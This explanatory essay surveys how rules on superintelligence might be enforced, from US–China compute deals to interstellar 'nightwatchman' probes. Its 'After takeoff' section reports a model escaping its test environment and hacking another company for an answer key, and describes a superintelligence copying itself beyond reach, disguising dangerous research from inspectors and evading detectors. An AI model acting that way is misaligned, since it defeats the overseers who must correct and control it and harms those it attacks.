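This safeguard has to work because the plan would greatly increase the world's computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under the plan, computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A breach detected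 after several days could then be detected too late.

Forethought worries most that neither side would carry out the attack. If America broke the deal, the same fear of retaliation that keeps the peace between nuclear powers would stop China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to America. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as America, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive.

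Suppose this destruction would do China 60 units of harm, and an uncontrolled or hostile superintelligence would do it 100. Even if destruction removed the whole danger, China should choose it only if it thought disaster was more than 60 percent likely. An American president with a fairly convincing safety argument could therefore break the rules, betting that China would not carry out the destruction. Kokotajlo accepts this. He wants the button to harm whoever uses it, so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute, and he thinks a breach too mild to provoke its use would still be less dangerous than today's race.

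Forethought suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AIs, which would make the threat more believable but leave no time to correct a false alarm. It leans instead towards banning new data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but notes that a country can't undo the invention of an algorithm the way it can destroy a data centre.

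### Where governments stand

The technology for checking such a deal isn't ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special monitoring hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, preparing Plan A's technology would take one to two years. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, a government that waits for clear signs of takeoff will start too late to have the technology ready.

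The United States and China haven't agreed to slow down either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Trump administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, but finds that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does happen.

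He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One measure would make American companies spend 80 percent of their computing power on serving customers and only 20 percent on research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. It would slow China too, because Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American ideas. No foreign power would have to threaten anyone, but the slowdown would last only as long as American politicians wanted it to.

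### After takeoff

All these plans put pressure on a government before it has superintelligence. A government has cities and an economy to lose, and its data centres are in known locations. If it gives in, it can order its engineers to stop work.

A superintelligence might not obey its own government. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. A far more capable system could ignore a treaty that its government had signed in good faith. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such a system might come to rule over states.

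Several requirements of enforcement would then fail together. The system could have copied itself to computers that nobody was watching, so the authority might be unable to reach it. It would also be hard to punish, because a threat to its country's cities would give it no reason to yield if it didn't care about the people in them, and perhaps nobody would know what it did care about. Inspectors could no longer trust what they saw, because the system could disguise dangerous research as harmless.

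States could still cut the power to a superintelligence for as long as it depended on chips they could find. Plan A relies on this during the 2030s, when the AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. But Astral Codex Ten concedes that these safeguards would not contain a true superintelligence.

States could also build limits into the leader's systems before takeoff. Patell and Guest consider weapons that work only in certain places, which is fairly easy to verify because it depends only on the weapon's location. They also consider assets that lock or degrade if their owner attacks first. The owner could escape such limits by training a new AI without them, so the scheme would also have to detect that training and shut down the existing assets in response. A detector monitoring a superintelligence would have to keep working even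 while the superintelligence looked for ways around it.

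## Could a civilisation in another star system see a takeoff and act in time?

A state on Earth can photograph a rival's data centres from orbit and hit them with missiles within an hour. An authority in another star system would learn of a takeoff years after it happened, because the news could travel no faster than light. Its ships would then take even longer to arrive.

Suppose the authority is d light-years away and its ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light. The news reaches it d years after takeoff, and the ships need another d/v years to arrive. They therefore get there

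d(1 + 1/v)

years after takeoff. If the authority is 100 light-years away and its ships travel at half the speed of light, that is 100 + 200 = 300 years. Even a radio message telling the newcomer to stop would take 2d, or 200 years.

| Distance (light-years) | Radio warning arrives after | Ships at 0.1 of light speed | Ships at 0.5 | Ships at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 110 years | 30 years | 20 years |
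| 100 | 200 years | 1,100 years | 300 years | 201 years |
| 200 | 400 years | 2,200 years | 600 years | 402 years |
| 430 | 860 years | 4,730 years | 1,290 years | 864 years |

The last two distances come from *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), which tries to apply the lessons of nuclear deterrence to interstellar war. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, which Korhonen considers highly optimistic, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. With 100,000 civilisations, they would be about 430 light-years apart.

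The formula also assumes that the authority has ships ready and can see the takeoff. Software improving itself inside a few buildings would be invisible from another star. The first visible sign might be the newcomer rebuilding its own solar system.

### What the newcomer could do first

That rebuilding could be quick. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how fast a civilisation could spread through the universe with technology that known physics allows. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn it into mirrors orbiting the Sun, which supply power for more mining. If each batch of mirrors takes five years to build and place, the machines use up the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

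The finished mirrors would power a launcher for replicators, machines that build copies of themselves from the material they find. If each replicator weighs 30 grams, not counting the rocket that slows it down, six hours of power is enough to send replicators to every galaxy within reach. If each weighs 500 tons, the same project takes between about 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. But a newcomer that only wants the nearby stars needs far fewer launches. At half the speed of light, the launcher could send one of the heavy replicators about every two minutes, so launching one to each of 10,000 stars would take about two weeks.

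Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of their design are the assumptions about dust between the galaxies and rocket efficiency. A newcomer heading for neighbouring stars could travel more slowly and avoid much of both problems. The mining could also take longer than they expect. If it took ten times as long, the authority in the 300-year example would arrive at about the time the mirrors were finished.

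To arrive within 31 years at half the speed of light, the authority would have to live within 10.4 light-years. Only about a dozen stars are that close to the Sun. Even if the Galaxy had a million civilisations, the chance of one being within that distance would be about 6 in 10,000.

The authority might notice its neighbour earlier. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, note that radio and television signals have been leaking from Earth for about a century. If a newcomer starts broadcasting 100 years before its takeoff, and the authority sets out as soon as it detects the signals, ships travelling at half the speed of light would arrive in time from up to 33 light-years away. With a million civilisations, there is about a 2 percent chance that one is that close. Signs of life would give far more notice, since Earth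 has had life for billions of years, but an authority that set out as soon as it saw them would arrive long before anyone had built a computer and would have to wait.

### Punishment three centuries late

A distant authority could still broadcast its rule long before any takeoff and threaten to punish a breach whenever its ships arrived. How strongly this deters the newcomer depends on its patience. In the earlier example, the newcomer lost 5 by obeying the rule, and the enforcer threatened damage worth 60. If the newcomer discounts the future by 1 percent a year, that damage in 300 years' time counts as only about 3 today, so it breaks the rule even if punishment is certain. At 0.1 percent a year, the damage counts as about 44, so the threat can still deter it. A superintelligence might discount the future very little, as Thompson expects.

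The newcomer would also have 300 years to prepare. If it launched probes at half the speed of light after 31 years, the first would be about 134 light-years away when the authority's ships reached its home star. By then, destroying the home system would not destroy the civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a group fleeing towards the most distant galaxies could never be caught if it left fast enough, because the expansion of the universe would carry its destination out of the pursuers' reach. Late punishment might therefore deter a newcomer that is patient and attached to its home, but probably not one whose main aim is to spread.

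A machine stationed in the outer solar system would be only hours away at the speed of light. It could see the first mines open on Mercury and stop the work before there were enough mirrors to matter. (A founding civilisation could get the same advantage by sending an enforcer along with its colonists.) The machine couldn't wait for instructions, because an authority 100 light-years away would take 200 years to answer. The authority would have to define a breach in advance and trust the machine to follow its orders for perhaps millions of years.

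Such machines would take few resources for a civilisation that could already send replicators to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg call them "police probes" and suggest why a civilisation with no interest in using the universe might send them everywhere anyway. It might want to stop its own dissidents from escaping or another civilisation from taking the galaxies first.

### Deterrence between stars

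An outside power that arrives late or only partly succeeds risks being harmed by the newcomer. Korhonen considers whether a civilisation would destroy another just because the other might one day become dangerous.

The weapons would be simple, because anything heavy and fast enough to travel between stars can wreck a planet. A one-tonne spacecraft moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the 6.5 billion tons that Korhonen gives for all the world's nuclear weapons. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it carries 131 billion tons. By Korhonen's rough estimate, a telescope as good as Hubble might spot a large probe approaching at 12 percent of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before it hit.

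But to escape punishment, an attacker must identify every vital target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any third civilisation. If it is 95 percent sure of each of these four steps, the chance that somebody strikes back is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure, the chance is 34 percent. Korhonen infers from nuclear strategy that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything a civilisation has is enough to deter it. If retaliation would destroy the attacker, the attacker would need to be more than 99.7 percent sure of each step to get its expected loss below 1 percent.

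Multiplying the four figures assumes that the four successes are independent, and they probably aren't. An attacker with superb telescopes is likely to be good at both finding targets and hitting them. If the four steps always succeeded or failed together, and each had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of punishment would be only 5 percent. That is still enough to make an attacker hesitate if it is as cautious as human governments have been.

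Survivors would be a lasting problem for the attacker because they would have good reason to hit back. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, there would be 7 billion of them in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says little more than 700, which would take growth of 2 percent.) Witnesses to the attack may include the victim's colonies, or even the attacker's own, whose inhabitants could fear being next.

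The attacker would also be working from old information. At 200 light-years, that information would be at least 400 years out of date by the time the weapons arrived. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees the pleasure boats and concludes that his warship has nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation could also set up a weak-looking decoy to draw out aggressors. These problems are much worse for an authority targeting a civilisation in takeoff, because that civilisation may change more in those 400 years than in all its previous history.

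Retaliation depends on knowing who attacked. Korhonen grants only that the victim might learn enough to work out the attacker's home. A projectile that flew straight would point back to where it started, but the attacker could have launched it from an uninhabited system. If attackers can easily stay anonymous, fear of retaliation will restrain them less. An enforcer needs the newcomer to believe its threat, so it would want to publicise the rule while concealing its own location.

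Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the case for expecting attacks. He draws on the "dark forest" idea, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, which compares civilisations to hunters who must shoot any other hunter they find. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and any of them might overtake the rest in a sudden technology explosion. In the simple game Naudé presents, the best choice for a civilisation that discovers the other is to strike first.

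The attacker in that game gives up nothing by striking and leaves nobody to retaliate, so the result is unsurprising. Suppose instead that a striker faces Korhonen's 18.5 percent chance of fatal punishment, and that each side considers its own destruction equally bad whether or not it struck first. Striking then makes sense only if the other civilisation, left alone, is more than 18.5 percent likely to destroy the striker. Seeing a takeoff could push an outsider's estimate above that figure. But the light it sees would already be old, and by the time its weapons arrived, the other civilisation might be able to defend itself.

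### Does space favour the defender?

If defence is much easier than attack, a newcomer that survives its first decades can ignore any distant authority. One advantage for the defender is warning, if it sees the flash of a weapon's launch. A weapon fired from d light-years away at a fraction v of the speed of light arrives d(1/v − 1) years after the flash. From 100 light-years, that is 100 years' warning at half the speed of light, but only about one year at 99 percent.

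Dust also does more damage to faster weapons. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a particle weighing little more than a billionth of a gram would hit a probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light with the force of a grenade. They assume that a probe could survive such a blast, and they warn that dust is much more common inside a galaxy than between galaxies. A defender could scatter more dust in the weapon's path.

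The defender can also spread out into space habitats. An attacker can predict where a planet will be in 300 years, but a habitat that changes its orbital speed by one metre a second will be tens of thousands of kilometres from its predicted position a year later. The defender can also use its star's whole energy output in the fighting, while the attacker has only what it sent.

The attacker, though, needs only some of its shots to get through. It also has a star's energy output, and could fire thousands of projectiles that take few resources to build and steer themselves in the last few hours. Breaking up a projectile doesn't remove its energy, and the fragments may still hit a planet. Korhonen assumes that no defence works every time, and that technology eventually stops making habitats much safer. Anything that has to stay on a planet therefore remains exposed, including the biological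 population of the newcomer's world.

Whether the attacker has the advantage may therefore depend on the target. An attacker could devastate a planet but would struggle to eliminate a civilisation spread over thousands of moving habitats. Devastating a planet might be enough to make a newcomer obey if it cares about that planet, but would not work against a superintelligence that has moved everything it values into space. The authority would also find it hard to defend its own planets if the newcomer fired back.

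### Could an enforcer already be here?

The delay disappears if the enforcer arrived long ago. *The Zoo Hypothesis*, a short paper by John A. Ball (1973), suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that we see no sign of it because it has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. The hypothesis predicts that we will never find the keepers, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to make sure of it (Ball, quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015). This prediction makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

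The keepers would be nearby when a takeoff began, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how they would respond. Baum and colleagues mention that the keepers might be waiting for a milestone, such as humanity's first deliberate messages to other stars, before revealing themselves.

A zoo also needs an enforcer among the keepers, because a single ship or message from any of them would end the secrecy. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, considers whether the first civilisation could have set the rules for all later ones. Hair simulated civilisations appearing at times drawn from a bell curve, and found that the first could have had the Galaxy to itself for a very long time. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan gives Hair's figure as up to 300 million years.

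Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, adds distance to this model. For each civilisation and the next one to appear, he calculates

H = (c × gap in time)² − (distance)²,

where c is the speed of light. If H is positive, the earlier civilisation can get a signal to the later one before the later one is able to receive it, and so can influence it from the start. If two civilisations appear 20,000 years apart but are separated by 30,000 light-years, H is negative and the second develops its own customs first.

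Forgan placed up to 10,000 civilisations at random in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy and ran the model 10,000 times. The chain of influence between civilisations broke repeatedly. He then used a more realistic simulation of how stars and planets form, in which the chain broke in all 30 runs with few civilisations and hardly formed in a crowded galaxy.

The first civilisation might keep control despite a broken link, since it might reach the third civilisation even if the second can't. Forgan accepts this but thinks the first civilisation would have to survive for an extremely long time. He therefore models whole groups of civilisations in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016). The first civilisation starts a group, and every later one that hears from it in time joins. The others start their own groups.

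When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average, the Galaxy split into about three groups at best, and only with more than 1,000 civilisations whose arrival times had a standard deviation of just 1 million years. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, nearly every civilisation was alone unless there were more than 300. 500 civilisations never formed a single group unless they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Forgan concludes that a galaxy-wide club generally needs many civilisations that last for millions of years and appear within a few million years of each other.

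These models cover influence by signal, which ends when the sender dies, whereas police probes could outlast their makers. A ship at half the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about 200,000 years, so a civilisation with a head start of 300 million years would have time to put a probe at every star. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that this needs no agreement between cultures, because one decision-maker could have written the probes' programming and made it unchangeable. But the probes would have to keep working, and those at each star would have to be strong enough to stop a latecomer from rebelling.

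The makers could even come from another galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes leaving two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. They also note that our survival is evidence against the existence of machines built to wipe out young civilisations, since it would have been easy to put one here. But it isn't evidence against machines that wait for a particular act that nobody on Earth has yet committed, such as launching replicators.

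*Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) reports a paper by Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who think that either we live in some kind of zoo or the Galaxy has no other technological civilisations. They also have doubts about the zoo, because the keepers would have had to follow the same rules for perhaps billions of years, and civilisations that fill a galaxy would find it hard to hide their waste heat and drifting debris. Amri Wandel suggests that keepers interested only in technological societies would have needed to hide for just a few thousand years. A few dormant machines would also be much easier to hide than a galaxy full of inhabited planets.

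### Hanson's sibling civilisation

The economist Robin Hanson has described an enforcer that doesn't need the agreement of a whole galaxy. In his essay *UFOs*, he tries to show how aliens could explain reports of strange flying objects without assuming anything absurd.

In his story, life begins only once per million galaxies. It began on a planet he calls Eden, and a rock knocked loose from Eden carried it to the stellar nursery where the Sun and thousands of other stars were forming close together. Rocks then spread it among their planets, and the stars drifted apart. On a planet around one of these stars, a civilisation arose millions of years before ours. It banned its own members from expanding through space, then searched for the other stars from its nursery and came here to stop us from expanding.

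*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, another of Hanson's essays, explains why anyone would impose such a ban. A central government may have ended overpopulation, unwanted competition or gradual drift in its people's values. Independent colonies could bring these problems back, and would also lower the government's status. According to Hanson, humans may well face the same choice within a few centuries.

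The ban has to be almost perfect, because a single group that escapes and multiplies can undo it. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 million years, the ban must keep the risk of an escape to about one in a billion per year or less. A commenter on the essay notes that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. Keeping everybody in one star system would make the ban easier to enforce, but the expedition to Earth is an exception to it.

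In Hanson's story, aliens could be here although the rest of the universe looks dead, because they are few, all come from one source, and have deliberately left the sky untouched. The story also puts an enforcer in place before takeoff. The aliens' odd behaviour is harder to explain. Hanson suggests that they want us to obey willingly, so they show off just enough for us to look up to them and copy their way of life. On his account, they don't talk because we would ask questions and hate some of the answers. Their government might also fear that humans would win over talkative representatives.

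This would be a strange way to enforce anything, because compellence needs a clear demand and these visitors leave people to guess that there is one. If copying fails, the visitors would presumably have to use force.

Hanson divides the story into four steps: life reached Earth in the stellar nursery, a sibling star produced a much older civilisation that lasted, that civilisation banned expansion and came here to enforce the ban, and it behaves as UFO reports describe. He gives each step at least a 10 percent chance if the previous ones are true, so the whole story has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance before considering the sightings. In Econlib's *Alien bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan says Hanson doubts aliens are visiting now. Hanson still paid Caplan 10 dollars for a promise of 10,000 dollars, rising by 5 percent a year, if Caplan is ever convinced that aliens have visited in the two men's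 lifetimes.

Ten percent seems too high for the last step. Aliens could want a vast number of things, and showing themselves only in blurry glimpses would serve few of them. A plain message left on Mars would state the rule better. The sibling stars have also had billions of years to scatter around the Galaxy, so the visitors may have crossed huge distances without settling anywhere on the way. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* quotes Hanson's answer that people who struggle to explain human societies shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do. That is a fair reason not to rule the behaviour out, but it is also a reason not to give one particular plan a probability as high as ten percent.

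A completely hidden enforcer requires only the first three steps, which have a combined probability of at least 1 in 1,000 on Hanson's figures. Even so, a newcomer that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would give up at most a thousandth of what the enforcer could take from it or offer it. Obeying a ban on leaving the solar system would mean giving up vastly more than that, so the newcomer would expand unless it found better evidence that somebody was watching.

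### Grabby aliens

Hanson is also known for a model in which no aliens are watching. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and colleagues, divides aliens into quiet and loud. Loud aliens expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. The paper models a simple version of loud aliens, called "grabby" aliens.

The main evidence for loud aliens is that humans seem to have arrived early. Evolution on Earth may have had to pass several hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly as the nth power of time. With three, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is about 1,000 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars can shine far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear in the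 distant future. Loud aliens would explain why we are early, because any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before they filled the universe.

The argument is weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable, or if there were few hard steps. But according to the paper, humanity looks implausibly early unless both there were fewer than two hard steps and planets can stay habitable for only a very limited time.

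The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presents the model as an explanation for why we see no aliens in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*. If a civilisation a billion light-years away expands at 90 percent of the speed of light, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships arrive 111 million years later. At 99 percent, the gap is 10 million years. In both cases, we would see no sign of the civilisation for nearly all of the ships' journey.

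Hanson estimates that we will meet grabby aliens in roughly a billion years, if we last that long. They are too far away to know about a takeoff this century, so they can't enforce a rule on it. A newcomer that expanded would control many galaxies by the time it met them at a border, unless it chose to follow their norms with no one there to enforce them. A ban on expansion would leave it with very little by then. Hanson concedes that this would put any civilisation at a great disadvantage, but he thinks a danger a billion years away may carry little weight with the government imposing the ban.

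The two stories can both be true, because a sibling civilisation that never expands is quiet, and quiet civilisations may outnumber grabby ones. Conflict would come later, between governments that forbid expansion and aliens who never forbade it.

An empty-looking sky may also be weaker evidence of absence than it seems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of galaxy-wide engineering makes loud civilisations unlikely nearby, but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. It recommends looking for alien objects in the solar system and for faint signs of technology elsewhere. One proposal is to search existing images of the Moon. A newcomer that mined Mercury and the asteroids would search much more thoroughly. A hidden enforcer that wanted to stop it expanding would have to act before the first replicators left.

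## Could the enforcer be installed before a colony is founded?

A civilisation that founds its own colonies can send an enforcer with the settlers, so it doesn't have to reach each star before the locals become too strong. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, published in August 2026, would put such an enforcer on every probe leaving the solar system. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people against attack.

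Forethought took the idea from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement mentions in passing that probes might carry a nightwatchman to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought adds that the idea is older, and quotes an online comment by Avi Parrack, who thought a mature science of intelligence could produce an enforcer that was very capable yet "verifiably restrained".

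### Why punishment would come too late

Governments on Earth mostly punish people after they break the law. Across space, the delays described earlier make this slow, and Forethought doubts that anyone would be willing to do it. Suppose a colony conquers an inhabited galaxy. Its neighbours would all benefit if somebody punished the colony, but whoever did so would bear the losses of the war, so each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

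Distance also makes it hard to hold a government together. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did by ship between England and Australia in the nineteenth century, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

If defence is easier than attack in space, each colony could be safe from attack without a common government. But a well-defended colony could still harm the others. It might race to claim unoccupied stars, which would force its rivals to waste energy on ever faster probes and favour settlers who care only about acquiring more. It might create suffering on an enormous scale, and its defences would protect it from anyone who wanted to intervene. Or it might do something that destroyed everybody.

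### One reckless civilisation among billions

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, looks for disasters that could end a civilisation of any size. Settling other planets protects people against an asteroid impact, and settling other stars protects against a nearby supernova, but neither gives much protection against vacuum decay. On this hypothesis, empty space is only temporarily stable, and a large enough disturbance could tip it into a more stable state. A bubble of destruction would then spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming.

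Some of Stone's guesses about such dangers are as follows.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that hunt down life | 100% | 75% |
| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which may convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

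Stone gives ten such pairs of guesses. If the dangers are independent, these guesses imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one is both possible and deadly enough. The chance falls to about 74 percent if we exclude self-replicating machines, superintelligence and hostile aliens, which a strong defender might be able to resist. The physics is very uncertain. Forethought cites Damon Binder, who estimates a chance of about 25 percent that anyone with the most advanced technology possible could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

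Stone's main argument is about numbers. Let p be the chance that one star system ever triggers such a disaster, and N the number of inhabited systems. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at one in a billion, this gives:

| Independent star systems | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
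| 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If people settled that many systems, each would need a risk below about one in 10 trillion to keep the overall risk under 1 percent. Each system's risk rises the longer the system lasts. It may not be tiny even at the start, because someone could have a moral reason to cause the disaster. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering across a whole galaxy.

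However, the systems are not fully independent, because they all have the same physics. Binder puts the chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at 25 percent, so the chance that someone triggers it deliberately can't exceed that, however many systems there are.

The systems' choices may also be correlated. If every system ran the same software and always made the same choice, 100 billion systems would be no more dangerous than one. If they acted in families of a million, there would be only 100,000 independent choices, and the chance of disaster would be 0.01 percent. But a small share of independent systems could undo most of this benefit. If 99.9 percent of systems acted as one and the other 100 million chose independently, the chance would rise to 9.5 percent.

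Stone accepts that the danger would largely disappear if advanced civilisations came to agree about what matters, at least enough that none would risk destroying everyone else. But if the chance of such agreement were 60 percent, and otherwise 100 billion systems went their own ways, the risk would still be about 40 percent.

### How the nightwatchman would work

A colony begins as a single probe with no industry, and the nightwatchman aboard is already a superintelligence, so it starts with a decisive strategic advantage. Its task is to keep that advantage as the colony grows. It might have to monitor the build-up of industry and the creation of any new superintelligence, which would have to be either loyal to the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it.

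The code would forbid violating others' property rights, endangering the universe and creating astronomical suffering. Some of these acts would be irreversible, so the nightwatchman would have to prevent them. To do that, it or a delegate it trusted would probably need to audit how the colonists used their computers and other resources. Otherwise, the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

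No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, and none could break the rules against wasteful racing. Each colony would therefore supply a nightwatchman to every colony it founded. But if one nightwatchman failed, the colonies founded from its system could also go unguarded. If every colony founded ten others, a single unguarded one could have 1,110 unguarded descendants after three generations.

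Forethought would allow exceptions for probes that are very slow or can't replicate themselves. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. A nightwatchman travelling at half the speed of light takes 20 years, so it could leave almost 80 years later and still arrive first. Leaving later wouldn't work against a probe travelling close to the speed of light. Forethought therefore wants the nightwatchman in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or found a colony capable of a galactic disaster. Nobody yet knows how advanced such a probe would have to be.

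The founders might also delay all expansion while they worked out the rules and learned what the most advanced technology could do. Somebody would have to enforce that delay on every person and AI in the solar system, and the nightwatchman couldn't do it, because it starts work only after somebody has put it aboard.

It could make trade between distant colonies easier, though. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to fill some of his computers with pure happiness, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. With a nightwatchman at each end, the two could choose to make the contract binding and have the local nightwatchman check that each side complies. Forethought also considers letting nightwatchmen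 collect taxes for things that benefit everybody, such as research or defence against aliens, but is less sure about this.

Legitimate authorities could update the rules by sending messages to every nightwatchman, perhaps after a vote. An update from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant settlements out of reach of any message. Updates also couldn't protect anyone from a colony that triggered vacuum decay as soon as it discovered how, because the bubble would travel as fast as the warning. Forethought doesn't expect to need such updates, since scientists would probably have identified the dangers before the first launch. Stone is less confident, and compares predicting such dangers today to asking an ancient Roman how artificial intelligence might bring down a modern civilisation.

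Forethought asks for the nightwatchmen to be 100 percent reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures in the whole future should be far below one. It imagines billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems. If one system in a billion attempted a disaster, the nightwatchmen would face a million attempts. To keep the overall risk below 1 percent, each attempt would need to have less than a one in 100 million chance of success. Forethought concedes that no system is that reliable today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software may make it possible.

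### Stone's other plans

Stone's own requirements for governing a galaxy are just as demanding. The system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to identify every route to disaster, detect anyone who took one, and be able to stop them. Stone remarks that this basically describes God. Stone has also considered less intrusive plans.

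One plan is to cap what any civilisation may own at less than it would need to cause a disaster. A single enforcer with far greater resources would eliminate any civilisation that expanded beyond the cap. The enforcer could count each civilisation's stars from outside without inspecting every computer, so the colonists would have more privacy. But a cap would not prevent dangers that take little energy, such as self-replicating spacecraft. Civilisations could also pool their resources, so if a disaster required the output of 1,000 stars and the cap were 100, ten civilisations together could cause one. Stone therefore expects the enforcer to oversee communications and draw borders, which would bring back much of the intrusion.

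The enforcer would also have to choose between concentrating its forces, which would often make them arrive too late, and spreading them out, which might leave them too weak to win. An enforcer strong enough to win at every star would be much like a nightwatchman.

Under mutual policing, the civilisations would join forces against any that exceeded the cap. Even those that didn't fear a disaster would have reason to do so, because they wouldn't want a neighbour to dominate them. This avoids the risk of a single ruler becoming corrupt, but it relies on the same diverging civilisations that the cap was meant to restrain. A few that thought the cap foolish could combine their resources, and the rest might leave the fighting to others, as in Forethought's example of the conquered galaxy. Mutual policing seems better at stopping slow expansion, which neighbours have time to notice, than at preventing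 a disaster that one civilisation can prepare in secret.

Not expanding would keep the number of independent civilisations small, but nearly everything beyond the solar system would go unused. Stone doesn't think the strictest version of this is a serious option. In a looser version, machines without goals of their own could gather energy and materials from other stars while people expanded into virtual worlds, where they couldn't affect the universe outside. This would be a good future only if digital minds can be conscious and want to live like that. An enforcer would still be needed to stop anyone from leaving, but only around one star. Stone doesn't choose a favourite among these plans.

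### Could a bad code become permanent?

The nightwatchman would be so strong that nobody could remove a bad rule by rebellion. Forethought admits this is a serious drawback and says it is glad no past government could fix its laws forever. A code that was too broad or too hard to change might end moral progress. A reckless colony could find a way around a code that was too narrow, or rewrite one that was too easy to change.

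Forethought would make the code narrow and settle it only after long reflection. It argues that this may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe, and compares it with filling the universe with identical happiness or letting a wise AI make every important decision. The more important comparison is with leaving colonies alone, which would eventually lead to an irreversible disaster if Stone is right. In that case, even a mediocre code would be much better. If no galactic disaster is physically possible, the case for the nightwatchman rests on preventing waste and suffering, and a permanent code is harder to justify.

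The founders could test the rules within the solar system before sending anyone to another star. They might increase everyone's resources tenfold at a time and watch what goes wrong at each step. This would expose some mistakes, but not those that appear only after colonies have spent a million years apart.

Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had put the galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nothing would prevent astronomical suffering after the shutdown, and vacuum decay could still kill everyone in the galaxy where it began.

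### One flaw in every copy

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every colony. Forethought considers using different designs that enforce the same rules, but this makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

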